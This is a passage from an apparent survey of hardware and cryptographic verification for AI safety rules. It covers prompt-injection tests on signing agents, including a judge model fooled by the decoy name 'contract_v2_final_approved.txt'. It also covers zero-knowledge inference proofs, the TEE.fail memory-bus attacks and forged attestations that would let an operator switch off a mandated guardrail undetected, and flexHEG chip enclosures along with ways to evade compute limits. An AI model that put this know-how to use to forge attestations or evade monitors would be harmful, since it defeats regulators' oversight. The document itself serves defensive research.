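In one test, agents built on three different models had to read documents containing planted instructions. With the extra checks switched off for comparison, 26 of 144 attacks (18.1%) succeeded, while none succeeded with all the checks on. A quarter of the attacks tried to steal the key, which the comparison setup kept in an ordinary file for those attacks. The hash that the operator registers in advance was mainly responsible for stopping misuse.

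The system also uses a language model as a judge to compare each signing request with what the operator asked for. In a test with the other protections switched off, the operator asked for a signature on "contract.txt", and the attacker tried to substitute another file. When the substitute was called "appendix_b.txt", the judge blocked every attack. When it was called "contract_v2_final_approved.txt", the judge blocked nothing in 60 trials, and the attacks succeeded about as often as they did without a judge. The judge receives the file's name and size but not its contents, which helps explain this result.

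An operator can't register a hash in advance if the content doesn't exist yet, as when an agent has to find a bug and sign the fix. In such cases the system asks a person for approval. No attack succeeded in this test either, but nobody was there to approve the requests, so each one timed out and was counted as blocked. A person who sees "contract_v2_final_approved.txt" after thirty routine requests might well approve it. The researchers list approval fatigue as a limitation and have not yet capped the number of requests.

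KNOX and the keystore both rely on fixing the permitted action before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. The keystore's version is firmer because a person chooses the exact file, whereas in KNOX a model writes the list.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Enclave attestation depends on trusting the hardware's maker. Gloria Z points out that anyone who holds the maker's signing keys, or can certify new ones, could produce a valid attestation for any program without having the chip. With a Nitro Enclave, Amazon both runs the server and vouches for it. Users who don't want to trust a hardware company could ask for a zero-knowledge proof, which proves mathematically that someone carried out a computation correctly but reveals nothing about the secret data involved.

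*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) describes how a provider can prove that an answer came from a particular language model. The provider publishes a *commitment*, a short value that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. To answer a question x, the provider runs the model, gets an output y and computes a proof that the committed model gives y for x. The user checks the proof against x, y and the commitment. If the committed model does not give y for x, the provider would have to break the underlying cryptography to produce a proof that passes. NanoZK proves each layer's computation separately and links the proofs with hashes, so that the output of one layer has to be the input of the next.

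The user doesn't have to trust any chip, but still has to trust the proof software and know that the commitment belongs to the advertised model. NanoZK's security also depends on the difficulty of a mathematical problem that a large quantum computer could solve.

The main drawback is the time it takes to generate a proof. *DiFR* (2025) cites a 2025 system that took about 2,646 seconds per token, or word fragment, with a model of 7 billion parameters. The published systems compared in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) need between 0.02 and 0.9 seconds per token. Where their developers also timed the model without a proof, proving took between ten and a thousand times as long. The comparison is rough because these systems run on different hardware and prove slightly different things.

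The newest systems can handle large models. The figures in *Sable* (2026) work out to about 16 to 24 milliseconds per token for a model with 32 billion parameters, but its proofs don't yet hide the weights. According to *FlashProve-Next* (2026), the FlashProve system can prove the output of a model with 400 billion parameters, using about 72 times the GPU time the model normally needs to process its input. Smaller models can still be slow to prove. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) takes 14 seconds on a laptop for a toy model with 250,000 parameters. Wang projects about 14 minutes for GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, if a GPU proves one layer at a time. For live conversation, Wang relies on enclaves and similar methods instead.

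A guardrail such as Llama Guard is a fairly good candidate for these proofs, because it reads a text and returns a short verdict. At 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token, proving the verdict on a 500-token answer would take between 10 seconds and 7.5 minutes, compared with a tenth of a second for an enclave's signature. Checking a proof is much faster than producing it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a test in which a proof for a 7-billion-parameter model took 388 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds to check.

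A proof of this kind would close the OpenRouter gap by showing that the published Llama Guard weights produced the verdict, but it would not make the verdict more accurate. It would also cover only the model's arithmetic, whereas a wrapper in an enclave can check and record what an agent does with its tools.

Rounding can also change a model's output, because proof systems generally work with whole numbers while models normally run on approximate fractions. *FlashProve-Next* reports that the whole-number model in a system described by *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) picked the same next token as the usual version only about 85% of the time. A provider that wants to prove its answers therefore has to serve the whole-number version to its users.

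*Seal, Then Sample* also describes a faster proof that covers only a random selection of the model's layers. The provider first commits to the results of every layer, so it can't change them once it knows which ones the user will check. In a test on a small model, proving the two ends and 5 of the other 45 parts, chosen at random, took 22% as long as a full proof. The chance of catching a fault in one of the 45 parts was 11%. If the same fault occurred in 20 answers and an auditor checked each with a new random selection, the chance of catching it would rise to about 90%. This could work well for a regulator who monitors a provider for months, but it is little help to someone deciding whether to act on a single piece of financial advice.

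## TEE.fail and forged enclave attestations

Every enclave attestation depends on the secrecy of the hardware's signing key. On 28 October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and van Schaik LLC published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts this key from Intel servers. The servers had every update installed, and Intel's verification rated them fully trustworthy.

The attacker needs physical access to the server and a device that records the traffic between its processor and its memory. *Poster*, a short conference summary of the work by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes building this equipment for under $1,000, mostly from second-hand parts. Earlier research had put the cost at around $170,000. Some projects that depend on enclaves had argued that such attacks needed a laboratory and expensive equipment, so the lower price greatly weakens their argument.

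### Why patterns show through the encryption

A server's memory is on separate modules outside the processor. The processor encrypts an enclave's data before sending them there, and the researchers did not break the cipher. They exploited the fact that the encryption is deterministic, which means that the result depends on only three things:

ciphertext = Encrypt(key, address, data)

If all three stay the same, so does the ciphertext. Suppose an enclave keeps a vehicle's speed limit at a fixed address. The same encrypted value goes to memory whenever the limit is 30, and a different one whenever it is 80. An observer who learns which value corresponds to which limit can read the limit from then on without decrypting anything.

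In a technical paper on its memory protections, Intel (2026) calls this a dictionary attack, because the observer builds a list of ciphertexts and their meanings for each address. The encryption works on 16 bytes at a time, so a dictionary is most useful where those bytes take few different values. A secret key has too many possible values to list, but a program that uses the key also handles intermediate values that depend on it. If some of those repeat, they can reveal the key.

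Intel's older enclaves, on processors for personal computers, included a value in the encryption that changed with every write, so the same 30 looked different each time. They could also detect whether someone had altered memory or restored its old contents, a replay much like the one with the old speed file.

Intel gave up these protections to make enclaves bigger. According to Chuang and colleagues, the change was meant to raise encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. A value that changes with every write has to be stored, and the processor has to protect it from replay. Processors handle memory in lines of 64 bytes, so 512 MB contains about 8 million lines and 1 TB about 17 billion. Sakurai (2026) adds in *TEE Anchor* that Intel discontinued the older design partly because of its performance.

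AI models generally need the extra space. A language model with one billion parameters, small by current standards, takes up about 2 GB at the usual precision and would not have fit in the older enclaves.

Intel now offers an optional mode that stores a short check value with each line of memory. According to Intel's technical paper, this gives partial protection against physical changes to memory but none against replay, and the encryption remains deterministic. The check values use space that normally holds error-correcting codes, so the server can correct fewer ordinary memory faults.

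### WireTap and Battering RAM

TEE.fail followed two similar attacks that researchers published earlier in 2025. All three put a device between the processor and its memory.

| Attack | Researchers | Memory | What the device does |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue | DDR4 | Observes encrypted data |
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven and Birmingham | DDR4 | Redirects addresses, so the attacker can read and write enclave memory |
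| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue and van Schaik LLC | DDR5 | Observes encrypted data |

The type of memory matters because DDR5 is the newer standard. In *TEE.fail* (2025), an announcement from the day the attack was published, Intel says that the earlier attacks were specific to third-generation Xeon servers, while the new one extends to the fourth and fifth generations and to Xeon 6. The new attack also works against AMD's Zen 5 servers. AMD had added a feature that hides an enclave's encrypted memory from the software running the machine, but it can't hide the traffic from a device attached to the wires. Chuang and colleagues used this gap to take a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine.

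WireTap and TEE.fail only read memory. An owner gains nothing by reading the speed limit, so these attacks threaten the safety rule only because they expose the attestation key. Battering RAM threatens the rule more directly, because an owner who could write to the enclave's memory could change the limit from 30 to 80 after the file had passed its signature check.

In a note on the two earlier attacks, Intel says its mode with check values can add protection against Battering RAM. It lists the mode for fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, which are newer than the ones the researchers attacked.

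### A valid signature on a false statement

Each Intel server processor that supports enclaves has a certification key, and Intel signs a certificate for it. The processor uses this key to certify other keys, which sign the attestations. Someone who steals the certification key can therefore certify their own attestation keys and use them to sign any measurement. A verifier checking one of these forged attestations finds an unbroken chain of certificates back to Intel.

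*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 post by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes a forged attestation from the TEE.fail work. Intel's verification gave the forgery the highest rating even though its measurements were nonsensical. A careful verifier would catch this by comparing the measurements with the expected ones, but a real attacker would copy the expected measurements into the forgery.

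The forgeries also undermined NVIDIA's protection for graphics processors. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* explains that this protection relies on an Intel or AMD enclave around the virtual machine that uses the graphics processor. Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation while running workloads with no enclave protection. One of the two applications they attacked was a front end for a language model. They could also present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own.

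Suppose a regulator requires a company to run a certain guardrail on every answer its model gives, and accepts attestations as proof. Because the company owns its servers, it can extract the attestation key from one of them, switch the guardrail off, and attach a forged attestation signed with that key to each answer. Each forgery contains the measurement of the approved guardrail and the correct hash of the question and answer, so it passes the regulator's checks.

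Regular inspection, Weingart's condition for tamper evidence, doesn't help when the evidence is false. An IBM 4758 would have erased its keys when somebody cut into its wrapping, but an ordinary server has no wrapping around its processor and memory, so nothing erases the keys during an attack. The company needs to attack only one server, and only once, because the stolen key still works after the device is removed. Intel can revoke the certificate for a stolen key, but only after somebody discovers the theft.

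Most of the demonstrations targeted blockchain networks, many of which admitted anyone who could present a valid attestation. With WireTap, the researchers joined the test version of one such network, Secret, and received the secret value that protects its data. TEE.fail showed that a dishonest operator in BuilderNet, which handles millions of dollars a month, could profit from other users' transactions without detection.

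### The vendors' position

Intel and AMD both say their enclaves are not designed to protect against attacks of this kind. Intel points out that it stated the limits of its memory encryption in 2021, and it did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public register of vulnerabilities. Intel kept the same position after TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations.

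The companies published these limits in advance, and their assumption is reasonable for a bank that rents servers in a guarded data centre. Chuang and colleagues reply that many applications use enclaves explicitly to avoid trusting the operator. The companies' limits exclude the attacker those users were worried about.

Intel advises people who rely on an attestation to understand how well the machine behind it is physically protected, but an ordinary attestation doesn't show this. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that runs AI models for customers inside enclaves at a reputable cloud provider. The company knows where its servers are, but its customers can't confirm it, because an attestation from a guarded data centre looks the same as one from a server in somebody's garage.

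### Checking where the machine is

Much of the work published since then tries to supply the missing information. The simplest approach is a signed list of approved processors, which works roughly like this:

1. The organisation that runs a data centre reads the unique identifier of each processor and signs a certificate for it.
2. A verifier checks a machine's attestation in the usual way.
3. The verifier also compares the identifier behind the attestation with the organisation's certificate.

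A key stolen from the server in the garage fails at step 3, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to that server's processor, which is not on the list. In Sakurai's prototype, the extra check takes about 5 milliseconds and works with Intel, AMD and Arm designs, though the Arm hardware was emulated.

Intel has a version for its own processors. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft standard from July, defines a signed statement that a certain processor belongs to a named owner. Intel has released free tools for making and checking these statements. The draft provides no way to revoke a single statement, and Intel's tool makes each one valid for five years by default. If a data centre sells a server after two years, the machine could pass as the data centre's for another three. The seller can prevent this by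 resetting the processor's identifier, as the draft recommends, or by revoking the certificate used to sign the statement, which also invalidates every other statement that depends on that certificate. Sakurai's design, by contrast, includes a revocation list for individual machines.

Rezabek and colleagues link the enclave's attestation to a second one, from a security chip that the data centre has certified. This ties the enclave to the machine's owner and start-up software. Sakurai objects that the security chip has its own weaknesses and takes 300 to 550 milliseconds to respond.

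Both designs need somebody to trust the data centre. Rezabek and colleagues describe it as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party", arguing that the damage to its reputation from attacking its own customers would outweigh any gain. This is plausible when the customer is a bank, but less so for AI safety rules, because some of the largest cloud companies also develop AI models and would be vouching for machines that run their own products.

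Cloud companies have adopted location checks unevenly. According to the Ritual developer, attestations from Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds already carry those companies' signatures. When he wrote, ordinary Intel attestations from Google's cloud had no such signature, so he could run Google's published firmware at home and get an attestation that appeared to come from Google. He also reports that every blockchain network that responded publicly to the attacks either already restricted who could run a machine or began to do so.

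A location check can't stop a data centre employee who has the right equipment. The developer estimates that TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes, although a person would still have to get past guards and cameras and attach a device to a working server. The check also doesn't help if someone extracted the key before the server was delivered. Sakurai excludes both cases and leaves them to the organisation's own security.

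Guarding the building may not be enough. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracts the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors.

### Better memory encryption

The lasting remedy is encryption that changes with every write, as in the older enclaves, but at the scale of a modern server. Chuang and colleagues call for more research on it. Existing processors can't be converted because, according to Intel, no update can change their encryption circuits. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for new hardware.

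In the meantime, Intel suggests that programmers store random values alongside sensitive data and change them at every write, so that the same data no longer produce the same ciphertext. This takes more memory. The values have to keep changing because a fixed one only lengthens the dictionary an attacker needs to match ciphertexts to data.

### Which AI safety uses are exposed

How much these attacks matter for a safety rule depends on whether the person it is meant to restrain can get at the machine.

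Signed rule files are the least affected, because the private key is never in the vehicle's memory. An owner might still bypass the program that checks the file, but could not forge a file that other vehicles would accept. Zero-knowledge proofs are also safe from these attacks.

Rules meant to restrain an AI system or keep out a network intruder are only slightly more exposed. Neither the AI nor the intruder can attach a device to a memory module without a human accomplice, though either might use a key someone else stole or a software attack like the one on AMD's processors.

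The reliability of a chatbot's guardrail proof depends on where the bot runs. In the Proof-of-Guardrail tests, it ran in Amazon's cloud, where the developer had no physical access to the server. If developers could use their own servers, the proof would offer little protection against a dishonest developer.

Secrets on other people's machines are more exposed. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* lists training proprietary AI models among the existing uses of enclaves. An AI company might also install its model in an enclave on a customer's premises to keep the weights private, or a regulator might run confidential test questions on a developer's servers. In these cases, the machine's owner can get the secrets by reading the memory, without forging anything.

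Forged attestations are the greatest risk when an AI developer has to prove to a regulator or a foreign government what is running in its own data centre. KNOX has this problem whenever the company under test owns the server. A signed list of approved processors doesn't solve it, because the organisation under suspicion would be the one signing the list. The regulator could insist on a data centre that the developer doesn't own, station inspectors beside the servers, or require enclosures that keep even the operator out.

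## Tamper-proof enclosures for AI chips

An enclosure that keeps out even the operator would have to protect an AI data centre the way the IBM 4758's wrapping protects a single card. The proposal that goes furthest in this direction is the *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG. It puts an AI chip and a small supervising processor inside one sealed enclosure. The chip's owner can then prove how the chip has been used, or accept limits on its use that they can't later remove. The rules apply to computation rather than motors. For example, a rule might cap the number of calculations used to train a model.

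David Dalrymple developed the original concept, and the British research funding agency ARIA commissioned a three-part study of it. The first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), describes his idea. Each chip would enforce rules that several governments had agreed on. Its software would have no bugs and nobody could break its enclosure, so the chip would never need to report to anyone, and no authority would need to know its owner or location. The rules would also limit future rules, so no later update could add a duty to report.

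In the study, Dalrymple and three co-authors concluded that early versions could not achieve this. A chip's calculations don't show whether a user who searches software for flaws means to repair them or exploit them. Many safety properties are too vague to check automatically. Nobody would have good reason to think the enclosure flawless before it had been widely used, so inspectors would have to visit the chips. They would need a register of the chips' owners and locations, which the original design was supposed to make unnecessary.

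The study therefore broadens the idea. In the *verification* version, the owner can produce signed statements about what the chip has done, but the chip blocks nothing. In the *ruleset* version, the chip blocks forbidden work. In a *binding commitment*, which lies between the two, the owner voluntarily accepts a rule for a fixed period and can't revoke it early.

### The guarantee processor and the interlock

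The supervising processor, or *guarantee processor*, checks the chip's work, signs statements about it and decides whether to accept an update. An AI chip is too complicated and secret for outsiders to audit, but the guarantee processor can be smaller, slower and open source. This helps with Anderson's requirement that people be able to analyse the whole monitor. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the second part of the study, Petrie and Aarne (2025) would like the guarantee processor to be fast enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. It could then recalculate random samples of the chip's results and compare them with the originals.

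Anderson also required that nothing bypass the monitor. To meet this requirement, Petrie and Aarne propose an *interlock*, a component on the only path by which data and instructions reach the AI chip. The interlock encrypts whatever leaves the enclosure, and the guarantee processor controls which other chips get the key, so it can identify which chips are working together. Monitoring one chip alone wouldn't reveal this, because each chip multiplies matrices in a huge training run, as it would in any small job.

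The closer the interlock is to the chip, the more data it has to handle. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes about 75 simple operations per byte. An Nvidia H100 can do about 1.98 × 10^15 such operations a second, so they express the work as a share of the chip's capacity:

| Traffic to encrypt | Data per second | Share of an H100's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Between the chip and its memory | 3,000 GB | 11% |
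| Between chips, over direct links | 900 GB | 3% |
| To the rest of the server and the network | 128 GB | 0.5% |

Specialised circuits might reduce these figures, but the last row helps explain why they favour the network card. This card handles the least traffic, and data centres can already replace it with one from another manufacturer.

An interlock in the network card would also miss much of the data that chips exchange. In Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 chips, the chips exchange most of their data over direct links that bypass the card, so the interlock could check traffic entering and leaving the rack but not traffic over those links. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the card could also read the chips' memory directly, though they warn that a sophisticated attacker might be able to falsify those readings.

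### Counting calculations across many chips

The study's most detailed example is a limit on the number of calculations used to train a model, which regulators use as a rough indicator of how capable the model will be. A company could evade the limit by splitting one training run into several and describing them as unrelated, so the count has to follow the data from chip to chip.

Each interlock starts at zero, after its chip has been switched off for long enough to clear the memory. It keeps a log with a separate entry for every chip whose work could have influenced the data it now holds. When it sends data, it sends the log too, and the receiving interlock keeps the higher figure for each chip. Suppose chip A does 2,000 calculations and passes the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back:

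```
A does 2,000 calculations        A's log: A 2,000
A sends its result to B          B's log: A 2,000
B does 1,000 calculations        B's log: A 2,000 + B 1,000
B sends its result back to A     A's log: A 2,000 + B 1,000
```

The total is 3,000, which is correct. If each interlock kept only a single running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own work twice. A log with separate entries for a million chips takes up about 30 MB, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips in a large cluster exchange.

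At the end, the guarantee processor can sign a statement that the model took fewer than, for example, 10^26 calculations, without revealing the exact number. A company that wants to prove it has not trained a larger model anywhere can show that the certified jobs on all its chips add up to its entire capacity. The proof covers only the chips the other side knows about.

The obvious way to cheat is to stop training just below the limit, save the half-trained model outside the system, and load it again as if it were ordinary training data. To prevent this, the interlock records a hash of all incoming data. The owner must then show either that an auditor has inspected exactly that data or that the data existed some months earlier. With a limit of 10^26 calculations and a delay of three months, a model that needs 10^27 would take ten runs. Petrie and Aarne put the total delay at 30 months or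 more. Ten runs have only nine gaps, so 27 months plus the running time is more accurate, but either delay would be a serious handicap in a race.

The method has some gaps. Petrie and Aarne assume the interlock can measure its own chip's work correctly, and they list several possible ways to do so, including performance counters and power measurements. The log leaves out work done by chips that never send anything on, such as failed attempts to generate training examples. Petrie and colleagues also describe how a company could train several networks separately, each under the limit, and combine them into one system that sends each question to the most suitable network. They expect a system built from smaller networks to be less capable, so lowering the limit could compensate.

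Training methods also improve, so each year a company can train a more capable model with the same number of calculations. A limit that was strict when the chips left the factory may be too loose three years later, so somebody has to be able to lower it.

### Proving the past and binding the future

How strong the enclosure must be depends on what the owner wants to guarantee. If a company states that it used its chips last month only to run existing models, the regulator needs to know that nobody interfered with the guarantee processor during that month. A seal that shows tampering is enough, because the regulator can disregard a chip's statements once its seal is broken. Petrie and Aarne think data centres could adapt the seals and cameras that inspectors use to monitor nuclear material. Attackers can apparently defeat some of the older seals, but it would probably be difficult to do this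 to a large share of a data centre's chips without being noticed.

The number of chips matters a great deal. If inspectors take apart a random fraction p of the chips, their chance of finding at least one of n altered chips is

1 − (1 − p)^n

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the study's third part, Aarne and Petrie (2025) apply this detection formula to chips altered at the factory, but it works equally well for later tampering. If inspectors examine one chip in a thousand, they have a 63% chance of finding at least one altered chip when 1,000 have been altered, and a 0.1% chance when only one has. Tamper evidence is therefore much better at exposing a large secret training run than at preventing the theft of a model's weights, which may require opening only one device.

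A promise about the future is harder to secure. Suppose a company promises not to exceed the training limit for two years, then openly breaks the promise after six months. A broken seal won't deter it, so the enclosure has to disable the chip before anyone can remove the guarantee processor. Erasing the keys, as the 4758 does, would not be enough, because the attacker wants the chip itself.

The enclosure can detect an intrusion with a conductive mesh in its walls and a battery-backed sensing circuit, much like the 4758's. The circuit can measure the mesh's resistance or its capacitance (how much charge it holds at a given voltage). A newer method measures how radio waves behave inside the enclosure, but the prototype that Petrie and Aarne cite had been tested only with metal probes. They recommend many separate sensors, each able to trigger the response, so that an attacker can't disable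 the whole system by attacking a single point.

They describe three ways to destroy the chip:

- *Capacitors* charge up during normal operation and, after a breach, discharge into the chip at a voltage it can't survive. Manufacturers could add them without changing the chip's design.
- *Antifuses* are tiny connections that start open and close permanently under high voltage. A chip can contain millions of them and work only if the right ones are open. This is very effective, but it has to be part of the chip's design from the start.
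- *Nanothermite* is a material that burns at a very high temperature. A small electrical pulse would ignite a layer of it on the chip. This is the most experimental of the three.

A *physically unclonable function*, or PUF, lets a device derive its secret key when needed instead of storing it, and requires no battery. The key comes from tiny, random differences in the device's material, such as the exact electrical properties of the mesh. If somebody cuts the mesh, those properties change and the device can never derive the same key again.

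Physical unclonable functions (PUFs) have weaknesses. Deriving the key can take seconds, but some attacks require a response within milliseconds. While the key is in use, it passes through wires that an attacker might be able to probe. Losing the key stops the chip only if the chip needs something encrypted under it, such as its firmware. An attacker who gets a single unencrypted copy of the firmware, perhaps from a dishonest employee of the manufacturer, could get every chip he has opened working again. A PUF therefore protects secrets and signed statements well, but is a poor way to make a government keep a promise.

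### Heat and repairs

Nvidia's B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater, so trapped heat is a much bigger problem than it was for the 4758.

A thin enclosure could fit between the chip and its cooling plate, but it would have to conduct heat extremely well. Otherwise, the cooling plate has to go inside the enclosure, and heat must escape through the enclosure wall. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool, with radio sensors to detect any change in its shape. For liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside, so that no pipe would have to cross the wall.

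A larger enclosure, such as one the size of a standard server tray or a whole rack, is easier to build because it doesn't have to fit closely around a particular chip. But it has to let out more heat (over 86 kilowatts for 72 chips at 1,200 watts each), and an attacker who opens it reaches all the chips at once.

Hardware inside a sealed rack will also fail, and a technician can't open the rack to replace it. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected stops. The owner could install spare chips before the rack is sealed, which works fairly well where all chips connect through central switches. It is harder in a grid like Google's, where one dead chip disrupts the routes between the others.

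False alarms would also cost more than they do with a 4758, which loses only its keys, because this kind of enclosure would destroy an expensive chip. If one enclosure in a thousand did this by mistake each year, a data centre with 100,000 chips would lose about 100, which is probably tolerable. But a cooling failure that set off the temperature sensors throughout a building would destroy every chip in it.

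### Who can change the rules

The guarantee processor stores a list of N public keys and a threshold M. It installs new rules or software only if at least M of the keyholders have signed the update, as in the M-of-N scheme that *Governable AI* suggests. The threshold can depend on the type of change. A new value within a preset range might require a simple majority, and a complete replacement of the software might require two thirds.

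An update can also change the list of signers, or k itself, which is risky. Suppose ten states have one vote each and seven must sign. Seven of them could sign an update that removes the other three, and those three could never reverse it. The designers could require all ten signatures for changes to the list, but then any state could prevent its own removal, however badly it behaved.

A captured majority can do harm without changing the list. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a rule that slows down a type of chip used mainly in one country, perhaps to force that country to share its technology. A state is safe from this only if it can block a change by itself, which takes four of the ten votes in this case. (Aarne and Petrie's formula gives three, but the other seven votes could still pass the change.) They expect every major state to insist on a veto, so they prefer an arrangement in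 which a few major states or blocs act as *approvers* and must all sign every change. The drawback is that the approver least worried about AI then determines how strict the rules are.

Approving an update doesn't make owners install it. Rollback protection stops an owner from going back to an older version, but not from staying on the current one. Each version therefore has to expire, perhaps after three months, and the chip stops working if its owner hasn't installed a newer one by then.

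If the current version expires before the approvers agree on the next one, every chip in the system stops. A state that had secretly bypassed the seals on its own chips could refuse to sign in order to shut down everyone else's.

Aarne and Petrie's remedy is to let fewer approvers extend the life of the current version. The difficulty is choosing how many:

- If one approver is enough, a state could sign a stricter rule in public and secretly extend the old version for its own data centres.
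- If two out of three must agree, two of them can threaten to let the chips expire unless the third makes concessions.

One possible solution is to keep each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and won't sign two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

Another option is to limit the effects of a deadlock by having chips fall back on a permanent *baseline ruleset* when their rules expire. The baseline might allow any computation on a small group of chips and the use of certain approved models. It would also protect users from a captured majority. But nobody could force users to install corrections to the baseline, so a loophole in it could stay open for as long as the chips last.

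The approvers could also agree that rules may only become looser. This is easy to arrange by making updates voluntary, because owners will install only the ones that benefit them. It would suit a world that had banned most large training runs after an accident and wanted to lift the ban gradually, but it would not allow a training limit to be lowered as methods improve.

### How long it would take, and how well it would hold

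Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in flexHEG hardware would displace older chips in leading AI work 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer begins adding the hardware. They allow one to four years to add it to all the main chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the previous generation to stop being useful. If a manufacturer had begun in April 2025, when the study appeared, the change would be complete between early 2029 and early 2033, too late for the study's goal of deployment by 2027.

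The options that could be deployed sooner are less secure. Manufacturers could turn a processor already on the chip into a guarantee processor by updating its firmware, but an attacker with physical access can sometimes disturb its power supply just as it checks a signature, making it accept a false one. Software in existing enclaves could be deployed even sooner, but an owner with physical access can extract its keys, as TEE.fail showed. Petrie and Aarne prefer a modified network card with a tamper-evident enclosure. They think a separate project with $10 million to $100 million could have it in use within two to four years if it fits easily into existing data centres.

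In a footnote to the study, Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers would accept a cost increase of roughly 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations required the equipment, and 20% with strong political support. They don't estimate what a finished system would cost.

They think nation states can probably defeat the best existing enclosures, although no public attack has done so, and that the cost per device is hard to estimate. That cost matters less than it might seem. Suppose a specialist needs a week to open one chip without destroying it. Freeing 10,000 chips would then take about 200 years of work, which is impractical for a company that has to keep the effort secret. A government that had openly left the agreement could assign 1,000 specialists and finish in ten weeks. A flaw in the guarantee processor's software would be worse, because a single program might unlock every chip.

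Petrie and colleagues write that the enclosures would have to resist tampering by even highly motivated states. Today's enclosures fall short of that, on the study's own evidence. For now, flexHEG looks more useful for showing that a government has kept its commitments than for stopping a government that intends to break them.

### Objections and replies

The study raises the main objections itself, and some of its replies are better than others.

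**Backdoors.** A country that helps design the system could hide a weakness in it. Aarne and Petrie recall the suspicion that the US National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards. They propose an open design in which engineers from rival countries justify every choice to one another. If the countries don't trust each other enough for that, each could build its own guarantee processor and its own enclosure. The device would lock whenever the two processors disagreed, and one enclosure would sit inside the other. This is a good answer for the processor, whose logic people can check mathematically, but a weaker one for enclosures, where the science is less mature and a subtle flaw is harder to recognise.

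**Surveillance.** Equipment that records what a chip does might help governments watch their citizens. Aarne and Petrie reply that the owner always knows what a statement reveals and can refuse to provide it. They would also restrict enforcement to specialised AI chips and keep it out of personal devices. The right to refuse won't help much where the law makes the statement compulsory. Dalrymple's original design guarded against surveillance better because its chips reported nothing, but the study dropped that feature as impractical.

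Whoever can stop the chips has a great deal of power over the people who depend on them. In the study's design, the destructive response is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. But the ruleset version can have much the same effect, because a chip that needs a regular *operating licence* stops when the authority declines to renew it. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to a remote off-switch. They suggest that a licence from any one of several governments should be enough, so that no single government could shut down a user. That protects users well, but it also lets one lenient government keep a dangerous project running.

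**Lock-in.** If every approver has a veto, a bad rule could last indefinitely, because a state that benefits from it can refuse to change it. Aarne and Petrie worry most about a state that breaks the seals on its own chips and then blocks every correction, leaving everyone else bound by rules it no longer follows. They think this possibility alone could make enforced rules unacceptable to major states.

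This is one reason they lean towards verification, and they support it with a simple model of two rival states. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state, and winning an AI race is worth W. Losing is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe, which an uncontrolled race causes with probability c. If the first state to break the agreement wins the race with probability q, keeping to it is the better choice as long as

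W × (1 − c) × q < 1

With W = 1.5 and c = 0.1, q must stay below about 0.74. If winning is worth 2 instead, q must stay below about 0.56. Under verification, the other side can respond as soon as it detects a breach, which keeps q near one half. Under enforced rules, the other side must first find a way to unlock its own chips, so the cheater gets a longer lead.

The model probably makes agreements look more stable than they are. It assumes that losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe, but a state might well prefer second place, and giving second place any value makes cheating more attractive. It also assumes that the agreement completely removes the major risks. The comparison between the two versions depends less on these assumptions and is a good argument against sealing the rules more tightly than the parties can verify.

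### Prototypes and chip-security law

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne mentioned an existing flexHEG prototype that measured a chip's power consumption in fine detail. Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were using existing enclaves to produce records of how a model was trained. Petrie and colleagues add that others had already used enclaves to test a model without showing the questions to its developer or the weights to the tester. None of these is the full flexHEG design, which includes a guarantee processor and an enclosure that disables the chip.

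The study expressed the hope that export controls would create demand for such hardware. The bill that comes closest to doing so is the US Chip Security Act, which is meant to stop companies from smuggling advanced AI chips to China. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026.

Accounts differ on what the Chip Security Act requires. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relays a press release from another House committee, reports that the bill makes location verification compulsory. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reports that the bill doesn't force companies to build in either location tracking or remote shutdown. The committee's text supports the second account. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by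 a writer who claims no legal expertise, quotes a list of acceptable security mechanisms. The list includes periodic audits at the customer's site and signals that show a chip's location, and the Commerce Department would choose among the options. Rehman objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips before the audit.

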